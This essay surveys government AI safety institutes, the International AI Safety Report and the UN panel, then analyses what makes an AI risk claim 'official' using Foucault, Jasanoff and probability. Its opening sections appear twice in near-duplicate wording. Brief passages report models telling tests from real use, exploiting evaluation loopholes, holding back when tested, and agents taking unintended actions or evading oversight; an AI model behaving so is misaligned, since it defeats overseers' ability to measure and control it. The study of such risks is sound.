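# Government AI safety institutes, international scientific reports and the official status of AI risk claims

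## The government bodies that assess AI risk

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities and publish some of their findings. The first two, one British and one American, date from November 2023. In the same month, a group of governments backed an international scientific report on the risks of AI, and in 2025 the United Nations set up its own scientific panel. These bodies produce findings, for example that a certain model can break into a computer network or that there is still little evidence for some danger, but they do not regulate AI. Ministers take some of these findings to parliament and plan new laws around them.

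### Basic terms

Nearly all of this work concerns *general-purpose AI*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specific function. For example, a chatbot that can summarise a contract and write a computer program is general-purpose, unlike a chess program.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the best ones of its day. GPT-5 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it.

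An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. An evaluator might place a model in a simulated company network, tell it to break into the main server, and record how far it gets.

*Pre-deployment access* means that a developer lets an outside body test a model before the public can use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists one such case in its news, a joint test by the American and British institutes from when both still had "AI Safety Institute" in their names.

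A *scientific assessment* is a review in which appointed experts judge what existing research supports, without doing new research. The best-known examples are the reports on climate change from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

### The Bletchley summit

The UK government hosted about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

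The Bletchley Declaration says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, which it defines as the most capable general-purpose models and any narrower system that could do comparable harm. It lists deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and the signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also says that the most significant capabilities of these models carry the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". That is a strong statement for such a varied group of governments to endorse, but the word "potential" doesn't commit them to a probability. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten could sign it alongside one that put it at one in a million. The signatories did commit to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing tools for safety testing.

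On the second day, those two aims led to two kinds of body, one of which was the testing institute. Ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the governments agreed to build their own capacity to test models and to ensure that outsiders evaluated frontier models before and after release. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

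The other was a review of the research, then called the "State of the Science" report. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), every country attending welcomed it.

More countries welcomed the report than joined the statement on testing. China, India and Brazil welcomed the report, but none of them appears in the statement. The documents do not explain the difference, but it is probably because testing requires access to a company's unreleased product and sometimes expert knowledge about weapons, while a review of published research requires no confidential information. The governments in the testing group also spoke of working with others that had "aligned interests".

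Some participants wanted to go further. They suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous and require proof that it was safe before release, and that testing might begin during training. The summit left these ideas for later meetings, and the institutes began work without any power to stop a release.

### The institutes, the reports and the panels

**UK AISI.** The British government launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit as the successor to its Frontier AI Taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the UK science department and has no statute of its own. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The same paper says the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system "safe", and takes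 no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Its main output is evaluations. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), writing as the institute's director, reported that it had tested more than 30 advanced models and described a first *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on two years of those tests. The current directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in late November.

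**The US centre.** Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, a day before the British launch. It is an office within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the American institute was to turn NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into practical steps that federal agencies could use, while the British one would work at the research frontier. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in an executive order (Dinner 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified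 evaluations of national security risks, drafts guidelines, and publishes assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) sets out plans to share research, run joint tests, agree on how to interpret results, and bring in countries with less technical capacity. It is a statement of intent, repeatedly qualified with "as appropriate", and is not backed by a treaty. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It publishes shared practices for testing.

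**The International AI Safety Report** is the review that the Bletchley governments asked for. It is a publication rather than a legal entity. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Governments could comment through their nominees, but the writers had full discretion over the content, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. It makes no policy recommendations.

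**The UN panel.** The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, as member states had promised in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 experts. The UN's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* page describes it as the first global scientific body on AI. The members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, and the UN scheduled the launch of their preliminary report for 1 July.

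Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the **Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)** in 1988. Scientists write its assessments of climate research, which come out every six or seven years, and its 195 member governments approve the summaries line by line. The IPCC is the usual comparison for judging what an official scientific assessment can achieve, although it does not work on AI.

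| Body | Start | Legal form | Main output | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Directorate of a UK ministry | Model evaluations, trends report | Testing |
| US centre (CAISSI) | November 2023 | Office within NIST | Model evaluations, guidelines | Testing |
| The network | November 2024 | Forum of institutes, no treaty | Shared test practices, joint tests | Testing |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023; first edition January 2025 | Publication with a chair and a secretariat | Review of research on general-purpose AI | Assessing |
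| UN panel | August 2025 | Panel under a General Assembly resolution | Reports on AI and its effects | Assessing |
| IPCC | 1988 | Intergovernmental body | Assessments of climate research | Assessing |

### Testing and assessing

The last column of the table matters most. An institute's staff make new findings by examining a model, often under confidential terms and before release, and learning something that nobody outside the developer knew. An assessment contains no new findings. When the British government announced the "State of the Science" report in 2023, it promised a summary of the best existing research "rather than producing new material".

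Test results and assessments require readers to trust different things. Readers who doubt a sentence in the *International AI Safety Report* can look up the studies behind it and dispute them. They usually can't repeat an institute's test of an unreleased model, because the model, the test questions or both are out of reach, so they have to rely on the institute's competence and candour. An assessment, however, can only cover published work. If it doesn't mention a danger, researchers may have looked and found nothing, or those who looked may not have been free to publish.

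Assessments also go out of date. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that, since late 2024, the cyber tasks that the best models could reliably finish had been getting twice as long every five months. At that rate, they would become about six times as long in thirteen months, the gap between the first two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. An institute, by contrast, can test a new model within weeks.

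In practice, testing AI models and reviewing the evidence on risk depend on each other. UK AISI provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, and the government expected from the start that the institute's research would inform the report. The report also assesses the kind of testing that the institutes depend on. It found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

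### When a government says that a risk is real

On 7 September 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented UK AISI's figure on cyber tasks to Parliament. His statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), also described several incidents from that summer in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. Five weeks later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including "loss of control", and would look at how to identify and report near misses. The order of events doesn't prove that the test result influenced the government, and I would guess the incidents mattered more.

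## The government bodies that assess AI risk

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities and publish some of what they find. The first two, one British and one American, date from November 2023. That same month, a group of governments backed an international scientific report on the risks of AI, and in 2025 the United Nations set up its own scientific panel. These bodies produce findings, for example that a certain model can break into a computer network or that the evidence for some danger is still limited. None of them regulates AI, but ministers take some of their findings to parliament and plan new laws around them.

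### Basic terms

Nearly all of this work concerns *general-purpose AI*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specific function. The term covers a chatbot that can summarise a contract and write a computer program, but not a program that only plays chess.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the best models of its day, so the label is temporary. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model when the company released it in August 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it.

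An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. An evaluator might place a model in a simulated company network, tell it to break into the main server, and record how far it gets.

*Pre-deployment access* means that a developer lets an outside body test a model before the public can use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists in its news a joint pre-deployment test by the American and British institutes, from when both still had "AI Safety Institute" in their names.

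A *scientific assessment* is a review in which appointed experts judge what existing research supports, without doing new research. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

### The Bletchley summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government hosted about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society at Bletchley Park. On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later.

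The signatories saw "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, which they defined as the most capable general-purpose models and some narrower systems that could cause harm. They named deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as risks, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that the most significant capabilities of these models carry the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This is strong wording for such a mixed group of governments to endorse, but it is also cautious, because "potential" doesn't commit them to a probability. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten could sign it alongside one that put it at one in a million. The signatories did commit to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing tools for safety testing.

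On the second day, those two aims led to two kinds of body, the first of which was the testing institute. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met leaders of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the governments planned to build their own capacity to test models and accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

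The other was a review of the research, then called the "State of the Science" report. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), every country at the summit welcomed it.

Far more governments supported the report than supported the testing. China, India and Brazil all welcomed the report, but none of them joined the statement on testing. This is probably because testing requires a company's unreleased product and sometimes expert knowledge about weapons, whereas a review of published research requires no secret information. The governments in the testing group spoke of working with others that had "aligned interests".

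Some participants wanted to go further. They suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous and block its release until someone had proved it safe, and that governments might begin testing models during training. The summit left these ideas for later meetings, and the institutes began work without the power to stop a release.

### The institutes, the reports and the panels

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit as the successor to a smaller Frontier AI Taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is a directorate of the UK science department. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The paper also says that the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system "safe", and takes no responsibility for a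 company's decision to release a model. Its main output is evaluations. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models, and described a first *Frontier AI Trends Report* that draws on two years of those tests. Its directors are now Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in London on 1 November 2023, a day before the British launch. It is an office within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the two institutes as having different jobs from the start. The American one was to turn NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into practical steps that could support federal rules, while the British one would work at the research frontier. The American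 institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest name follows an executive order in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", as Dinner (2026) describes in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, drafts guidelines, and publishes assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

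A year after Bletchley, other countries also had institutes or similar offices. On 21 November 2024, the bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Commission met in San Francisco to found a common forum. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out plans to share research, run joint tests, work towards common ways of interpreting results, and include countries at all levels of development. The statement expresses intent, often qualified by "as appropriate", and is not backed by a treaty. The group, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, publishes shared practices for testing.

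The review that the Bletchley governments asked for is now the *International AI Safety Report*, a publication rather than a legal entity. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel could comment on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, and it makes no policy recommendations.

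The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, as member states had promised the year before in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 experts. The United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* page describes it as the first global scientific body on AI. Its members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, and the UN scheduled the launch of their preliminary report for 1 July.

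The IPCC is much older. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988. It publishes assessments of climate research every six or seven years. Scientists write them, and the IPCC's 195 member governments approve the summaries line by line. The IPCC does not study AI, but it is the usual standard for judging what an official scientific assessment can achieve.

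| Body | Start | Legal form | Main output | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Directorate of a UK ministry | Model evaluations, trends report | Testing |
| US centre (CAISSI) | November 2023 | Office within NIST | Model evaluations, guidelines | Testing |
| The network | November 2024 | Forum of institutes, no treaty | Shared test practices, joint tests | Testing |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023; first edition January 2025 | Publication with a chair and a secretariat | Review of research on general-purpose AI | Assessing |
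| UN panel | August 2025 | Panel under a General Assembly resolution | Reports on AI and its effects | Assessing |
| IPCC | 1988 | Intergovernmental body | Assessments of climate research | Assessing |

### Testing and assessing

An institute's staff make new findings by examining models, often under confidential terms and before release, and may learn something that nobody outside the developer knew. An assessment draws only on existing findings. When the British government announced the "State of the Science" report in 2023, it promised a summary of the best existing research "rather than producing new material".

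Readers who doubt a claim in an assessment such as the *International AI Safety Report* can look up the studies behind it and dispute their findings. They usually can't repeat an institute's test of an unreleased model, because the model, the test questions or both are unavailable to them, so they have to rely on the institute's competence and candour. But an assessment can draw only on published work. If it doesn't mention a danger, researchers may have looked and found nothing, or those who looked may not have been free to publish.

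Assessments also go out of date. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that the best models had been doubling the length of the cyber tasks they could reliably finish every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would grow about sixfold in thirteen months, the gap between the first two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*.

The institutes that test AI models and the reviewers who assess the evidence rely on each other. UK AISI supplies part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, and the government expected from the beginning that the institute's research would inform the report. The reviewers also assess the testers' methods. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous capability.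 The finding is awkward for the institutes because their standing rests largely on such tests.

### When a government says that a risk is real

On 7 September 2026 the UK's AI minister cited UK AISI's figure on cyber tasks in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). The minister also described several incidents from that summer in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. Five weeks later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including "loss of control", and would look at how to identify and report near misses. The order of events doesn't prove that the test result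 influenced anyone, and the incidents may well have mattered more, but the minister had used a government laboratory's measurement as part of the case for action.

The same phrase can mean different things in different documents. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In October the Cabinet Office used the phrase for autonomous systems that evade human oversight, a much lower threshold. Both positions could be correct, but a reader who saw only the phrase might think that the government had overruled the scientists, or that the danger had arrived in eight months.

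People who welcome government involvement point to the problems with leaving evaluation to AI companies. When the British government founded its institute, it argued that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge that only states hold. Policymakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma: if they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. A public body that gathers evidence sooner lets them make that choice with a little more information.

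Some of the distrust concerns independence. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) admire UK AISI but note that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Citing press reports, they write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The US centre's duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include evaluating American and foreign models and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A sceptic may wonder whether those duties conflict.

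There is also an older disagreement about which dangers deserve attention. At Bletchley, some participants held that disinformation, bias and inequality were already urgent, and participants differed over what should come first. On that view, a government that commits its laboratories and authority to frontier risks has made a political choice before it runs any tests. Every official statement on AI risk therefore raises the question of what state backing adds to it, and whether that backing makes it any more likely to be true.

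## What makes a risk claim official

A claim about AI risk can be official in four senses: a government body states it, governments endorse it, a government acts on it, or a law makes it binding. People often confuse these senses, which give very different reasons to believe the claim, and in some cases none. An invented claim, "this model can break into a company network unaided," helps show the differences.

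### Four senses of "official"

If a government institute tests an unreleased model and publishes that sentence, a government body *states* the claim. Others can then question the method, and the institute's reputation will suffer if the model turns out to be harmless. A careful report also defines its terms. "Unaided" might mean that nobody gave the model a hint during the attack, although the testers had switched off its safeguards and supplied a stolen password to start from. "Company network" might mean a simulation with nobody defending it. This sense of "official" is the most likely of the four to bring new evidence, because the institute has tested the model.

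Thirty governments then repeat the sentence in a summit communiqué, and so *endorse* it. Diplomats can now treat the claim as agreed, and a delegation that signed can't easily argue a year later that such models are science fiction. But unless some of the thirty ran their own tests or had their own experts check the first one, the evidence is still a single test. Governments can also endorse a report without endorsing its findings. Every country at Bletchley welcomed the "State of the Science" report in November 2023, before anyone had written it.

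A government *acts on* the claim when, for example, its health ministry orders hospitals to take old equipment offline. Action costs money, which suggests somebody took the claim seriously, but it doesn't show that anybody thought it was true. If a break-in would cost the hospitals £500 million and a precaution that reliably prevents it costs £10 million, the precaution is worth buying whenever the chance of a break-in is above 2%, so a minister who thinks the institute is probably wrong could still give the order.

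Last, parliament passes a law requiring any developer whose model can break into a company network unaided to notify the government before release. The phrase is now *binding*, so the law or a regulator has to settle which test determines whether a model is covered and who runs that test. A developer whose model is covered has to notify the government even if it thinks the official test is unrealistic. A model may therefore legally count as able to break in when it really can't, or the reverse.

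A claim doesn't have to become official in these senses in order. A government can act on a secret finding that no public body ever states, and a legislature can write a threshold into law before any model reaches it. UK AISI's figure on cyber tasks is clearly official in the second sense, since a minister repeated it to Parliament, but perhaps not in the third.

### Foucault's regime of truth

All four senses depend on people already trusting some speakers and procedures more than others. If a blogger and a government laboratory ran the same test, ministers would quote the laboratory. The French philosopher Michel Foucault gave the best-known general account of why this happens in a 1976 interview, *Truth and Power*. He argued that people produce truth under constraints, not as free spirits working in solitude, and that truth gives power to those with the authority to state it.

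On this account, each society has a *regime of truth*. The term covers the types of discourse that a society "accepts and makes function as true", how people tell true statements from false ones, how they sanction each kind, the techniques they value for finding the truth, and the status of those whose job is to say what counts as true. For AI risk, evaluation is one of the valued techniques, so a table of success rates counts for more than an engineer's hunch that a model is dangerous, even when the hunch is right. Institute directors and the chairs of international reports are among the people with the status to say what counts as true.

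Foucault went on to list five traits of the "political economy" of truth in societies like France. They fit the AI institutes unevenly.

1. Truth centres on scientific discourse and the institutions that produce it. This fits well, as the minister's use of UK AISI's figure shows.
2. The economy and the political system constantly demand truth. This fits too, since governments set up the institutes to get early warning of dangerous abilities.
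3. Truth circulates widely through education and the media. This suits the international reports better than the institutes, which publish only some of what they find.
4. A few large political and economic apparatuses dominate the production and transmission of truth. Foucault's examples are the university, the army, writing and the media, and for AI one would have to add the companies that own the models and can decide who tests them.
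5. Truth is a matter of political debate and social confrontation. The dispute at Bletchley over which risks should come first is an example.

A good score on this list doesn't prove much. A food safety laboratory would score about as well, and a theory that fits nearly every scientific institution doesn't help a reader decide which ones to trust. It's more useful as a prompt to ask who owns the equipment and who decides which speakers are heard.

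In the interview, Foucault defines "truth" as the rules by which people separate true from false and attach power to the true. He expressly does not mean the collection of truths waiting to be discovered. So even an accurate description of the regime around AI testing does not establish whether a particular model can break into a network.

The interview also describes the kind of expert who gains authority under such a regime. The older *universal intellectual*, with Voltaire as the prototype, was typically a writer who spoke for justice on everyone's behalf. The *specific intellectual* has authority because of expertise in a particular post, such as in a laboratory or hospital. Foucault's example of the transition between them is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer could intervene because he was directly connected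 to nuclear research and its institutions. But the bomb threatened the whole world, so an expert's warning about it was also a warning on behalf of humanity. Foucault thought this was the first time political powers had hounded an intellectual for his knowledge rather than for a general message.

In the interview, Foucault listed the "computer expert" among the specialists whose political responsibilities were growing. Someone who tests models at an AI institute fits the description closely, because the job gives access to an unreleased product whose dangers concern people far outside the institute. The position is also fragile. Foucault worried that specific intellectuals could be manipulated by political parties or left to fight local battles without outside support. A tester who resigns in protest loses access to the models, though not the expertise. Foucault conceded that such experts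 serve the state or capital, but he thought this showed how strategic their position is and was not a good reason to dismiss them.

### Science made for decisions

Foucault's account is too broad to explain what happens to a particular test result once it reaches a ministry. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, has studied this more closely. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) describes how American regulators used science in health and environmental decisions. Rule-making exposed the weak points in each scientific claim, and the regulator then had to rebuild a plausible scientific case for the decision. Jasanoff's 1990 book, *The Fifth Branch*, renamed this kind of work *regulatory science* to contrast it with ordinary research (Nerlich, 2014). Jasanoff's *Expertise and Regulatory Science* explains that both scientists and politicians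 can attack regulatory science partly because it has to meet both scientific and political standards.

The AI institutes mostly don't regulate, but their tests look a lot like regulatory science. *Expertise, Regulatory Science and the Evaluation of Technology and Risk* (Demortain, 2017) uses that term to include the ways people test and monitor technologies. In the invented break-in, the developer would ask why nobody was defending the network. A security researcher might complain that the testers stopped after ten attempts, when a real attacker would have tried a thousand. The minister would want a yes or a no by Thursday. No single test will satisfy all of them, so the staff have to decide what the result is for before they design the test. I think Jasanoff's account is more useful here than Foucault's, because it predicts where the arguments will start.

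Jasanoff's other main idea is *co-production*, the argument in *States of Knowledge* (2004) that the ways we know the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". "Frontier AI" is an example. Governments built institutes around that category, and the test results have since shaped how officials understand the risk. Jasanoff presents co-production as a way to avoid both natural and social determinism, so it leaves room for facts about the model. For example, redesigning the institute won't change whether the model can get past a login page. But the idea is hard to disprove, since almost any institution and its knowledge will have developed together.

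In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave the name *boundary-work* to the way scientists describe science to set it apart from something else, whether to gain authority and money or to keep politicians out of their research. One of his cases is John Tyndall, a Victorian champion of science. Britain at that time held national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for one selected hospital, and its death rates before and after would be compared. Nobody ever ran it, but the proposal caused a furious debate, which Gieryn takes as a sign of how much scientists wanted the standing that the clergy had.

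AI bodies do boundary-work too. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report*, does not comment on which policies are appropriate. Similarly, UK AISI refuses to call any system "safe". These limits give staff some protection from ministers who want political cover and companies that want a certificate, and they also protect staff from blame. The line between science and policy is less firm than it looks, though, because somebody still has to choose which harms to test for.

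Cash and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that efforts to make science useful to people who have to act are more likely to work when they strengthen its credibility, salience and legitimacy together. *Credibility* means that the technical evidence is adequate. *Salience* means that the information bears on a decision somebody has to make. *Legitimacy* means that people see the process as fair to their interests and values. A sound test of the invented model would lack salience if it came out a year after the model's release. An American test of a Chinese model might be sound and still lack legitimacy in Beijing.

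The three conditions can conflict. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement can damage a scientific panel's credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to policy. But these are conditions for influence, and only credibility has much to do with truth. A false claim can meet all three for a while if the experts share a mistake.

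### Agreement reached through criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino and the historian Naomi Oreskes think science deserves trust because it is a social activity. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Longino argued that individual scientists can't fully escape their own background assumptions, but a community can expose them. To do this, the community needs recognised places to publish criticism, some shared standards, a habit of changing its views in response to criticism, and a rough equality of authority among qualified people. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes argued that outsiders have good reason to rely on a consensus that a diverse community has reached through such scrutiny.

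Criticism from many experts helps expose false claims because each critic may find the flaw. If ten critics each have a 30% chance of finding the fatal flaw in a false claim, and they work independently, all ten will miss it only about 3% of the time. If they share the same training and the same blind spot, they will all miss it closer to 70% of the time. Readers therefore learn very little from the number of experts who agree unless they also have some idea of how different those experts are.

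*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the AI safety community is close-knit, with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on reputation and a risk of "epistemic monoculture". The 2026 paper proposes requiring researchers to document and share their work so that outsiders can challenge it. This is close to Longino's first condition, which is hard to meet when a test of an unreleased model is confidential. A second institute can help by repeating the test, but its team may well use the same software and share the first team's assumptions.

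Diplomatic agreement is different because countries can agree on a sentence without anyone having tried to refute it. The signatures on the Bletchley Declaration show that the countries agreed on its wording, and thirty signatures on my invented communiqué would show the same thing.

Longino and Oreskes are of limited help when policymakers need answers before experts agree, as they often do. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, wrote that "incoherence, not consensus" is the normal condition in many areas of policy-relevant knowledge. The interim report similarly acknowledged in 2024 that scientific consensus on the risks of advanced AI was still forming, so in many cases it offered no confident view.

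### Research on the institutes themselves

Few scholars have applied these theories directly to AI safety institutes. Recent work that draws on Foucault tends to be about the technology instead. *AI Literacy* (2026) treats language models as a new apparatus of power and knowledge, and examines whether users can recognise what the models leave out. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (2025) compares content moderation on AI platforms with the medieval Church's control of doctrine.

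Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) observe in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that the institutes use their "state-backed legitimacy" to encourage international coordination. In Cash and colleagues' terms, that legitimacy is a resource for persuading people to take part, and it doesn't make a test result any more accurate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates UK AISI's legitimacy as "strained", partly because ministers set it up without legislation. It rates the institute's accountability as "adequate", because the institute publishes evaluation reports and its testing software and a parliamentary committee can question it. A statute would give the institute firmer authority, but the accountability rating matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a result, because published methods let readers look for mistakes.

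A more sociological study, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, presented in August 2026, describes AI safety as a "space between fields" where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people and prestige. It examines how experimenters make speculative risks tangible, for example by building a small artificial setting in which a model misbehaves. The study treats the field's ambiguities as productive rather than as signs of immaturity or deception. That seems fair, but it leaves open the harder problem of when a result from an artificial setting is evidence about the world outside it.

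*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that safety practices, including evaluations, can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. If that's right, it is a serious objection to relying on evaluations as a substitute for law, but it isn't by itself a reason to think that any given evaluation's result is wrong.

### From "power produced it" to "it is doubtful"

A finding isn't suspect just because a government paid for the test, chose the subject and may benefit from the alarm. Foucault doesn't make that inference, and in *Truth and Power* he calls the hope of freeing truth from every system of power a "chimera". Even the boiling point of water has laboratories and standards agencies behind it. If there is power behind every accepted truth, its presence can't show which ones are false.

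Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, contains several good examples. One speaker traces talk of extinction to male status anxiety. Others attribute the public's fear to fiction and culture, or compare belief in AI doom to a new religion. Any of these might correctly explain why some people worry, but none is evidence about whether the model can reach the company's main server. It is the same mistake to accept a claim merely because it came from a government laboratory, since that ignores how the laboratory reached its finding.

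Origins do matter when they show that the process would have produced the claim whether or not it was true. Elementary probability makes this precise:

odds after publication = odds before × (chance of publication if the claim is true ÷ chance of publication if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the model can break in, or odds of 1 to 4. An honest and competent institute would publish the finding 80% of the time if the model could do it and 4% of the time if it couldn't. The ratio of those rates is 20, so after publication the odds become 5 to 1 and the reader should be about 83% confident. If political pressure raises the false alarm rate from 4% to 40%, the ratio falls to 2 and the reader should end up at about 33%. If the institute would have published just as often either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 20%, with no new reason to think the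 model is harmless.

The doubt is justified if ministers or companies influenced the scoring or decided which results were published. If ministers only chose the subject, the ratio for that test may be unaffected. Their choice can still distort the public's view of AI risks as a whole, because people who hear only about cyberattacks may come to think that cyberattacks are the main danger.

The kind of claim matters too. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can break in, even if a hundred failures were suppressed, but suppressing those failures would undermine a claim that it usually breaks in. A claim that the model can't break in is much more open to error, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Either could happen even in an institute under no political pressure.

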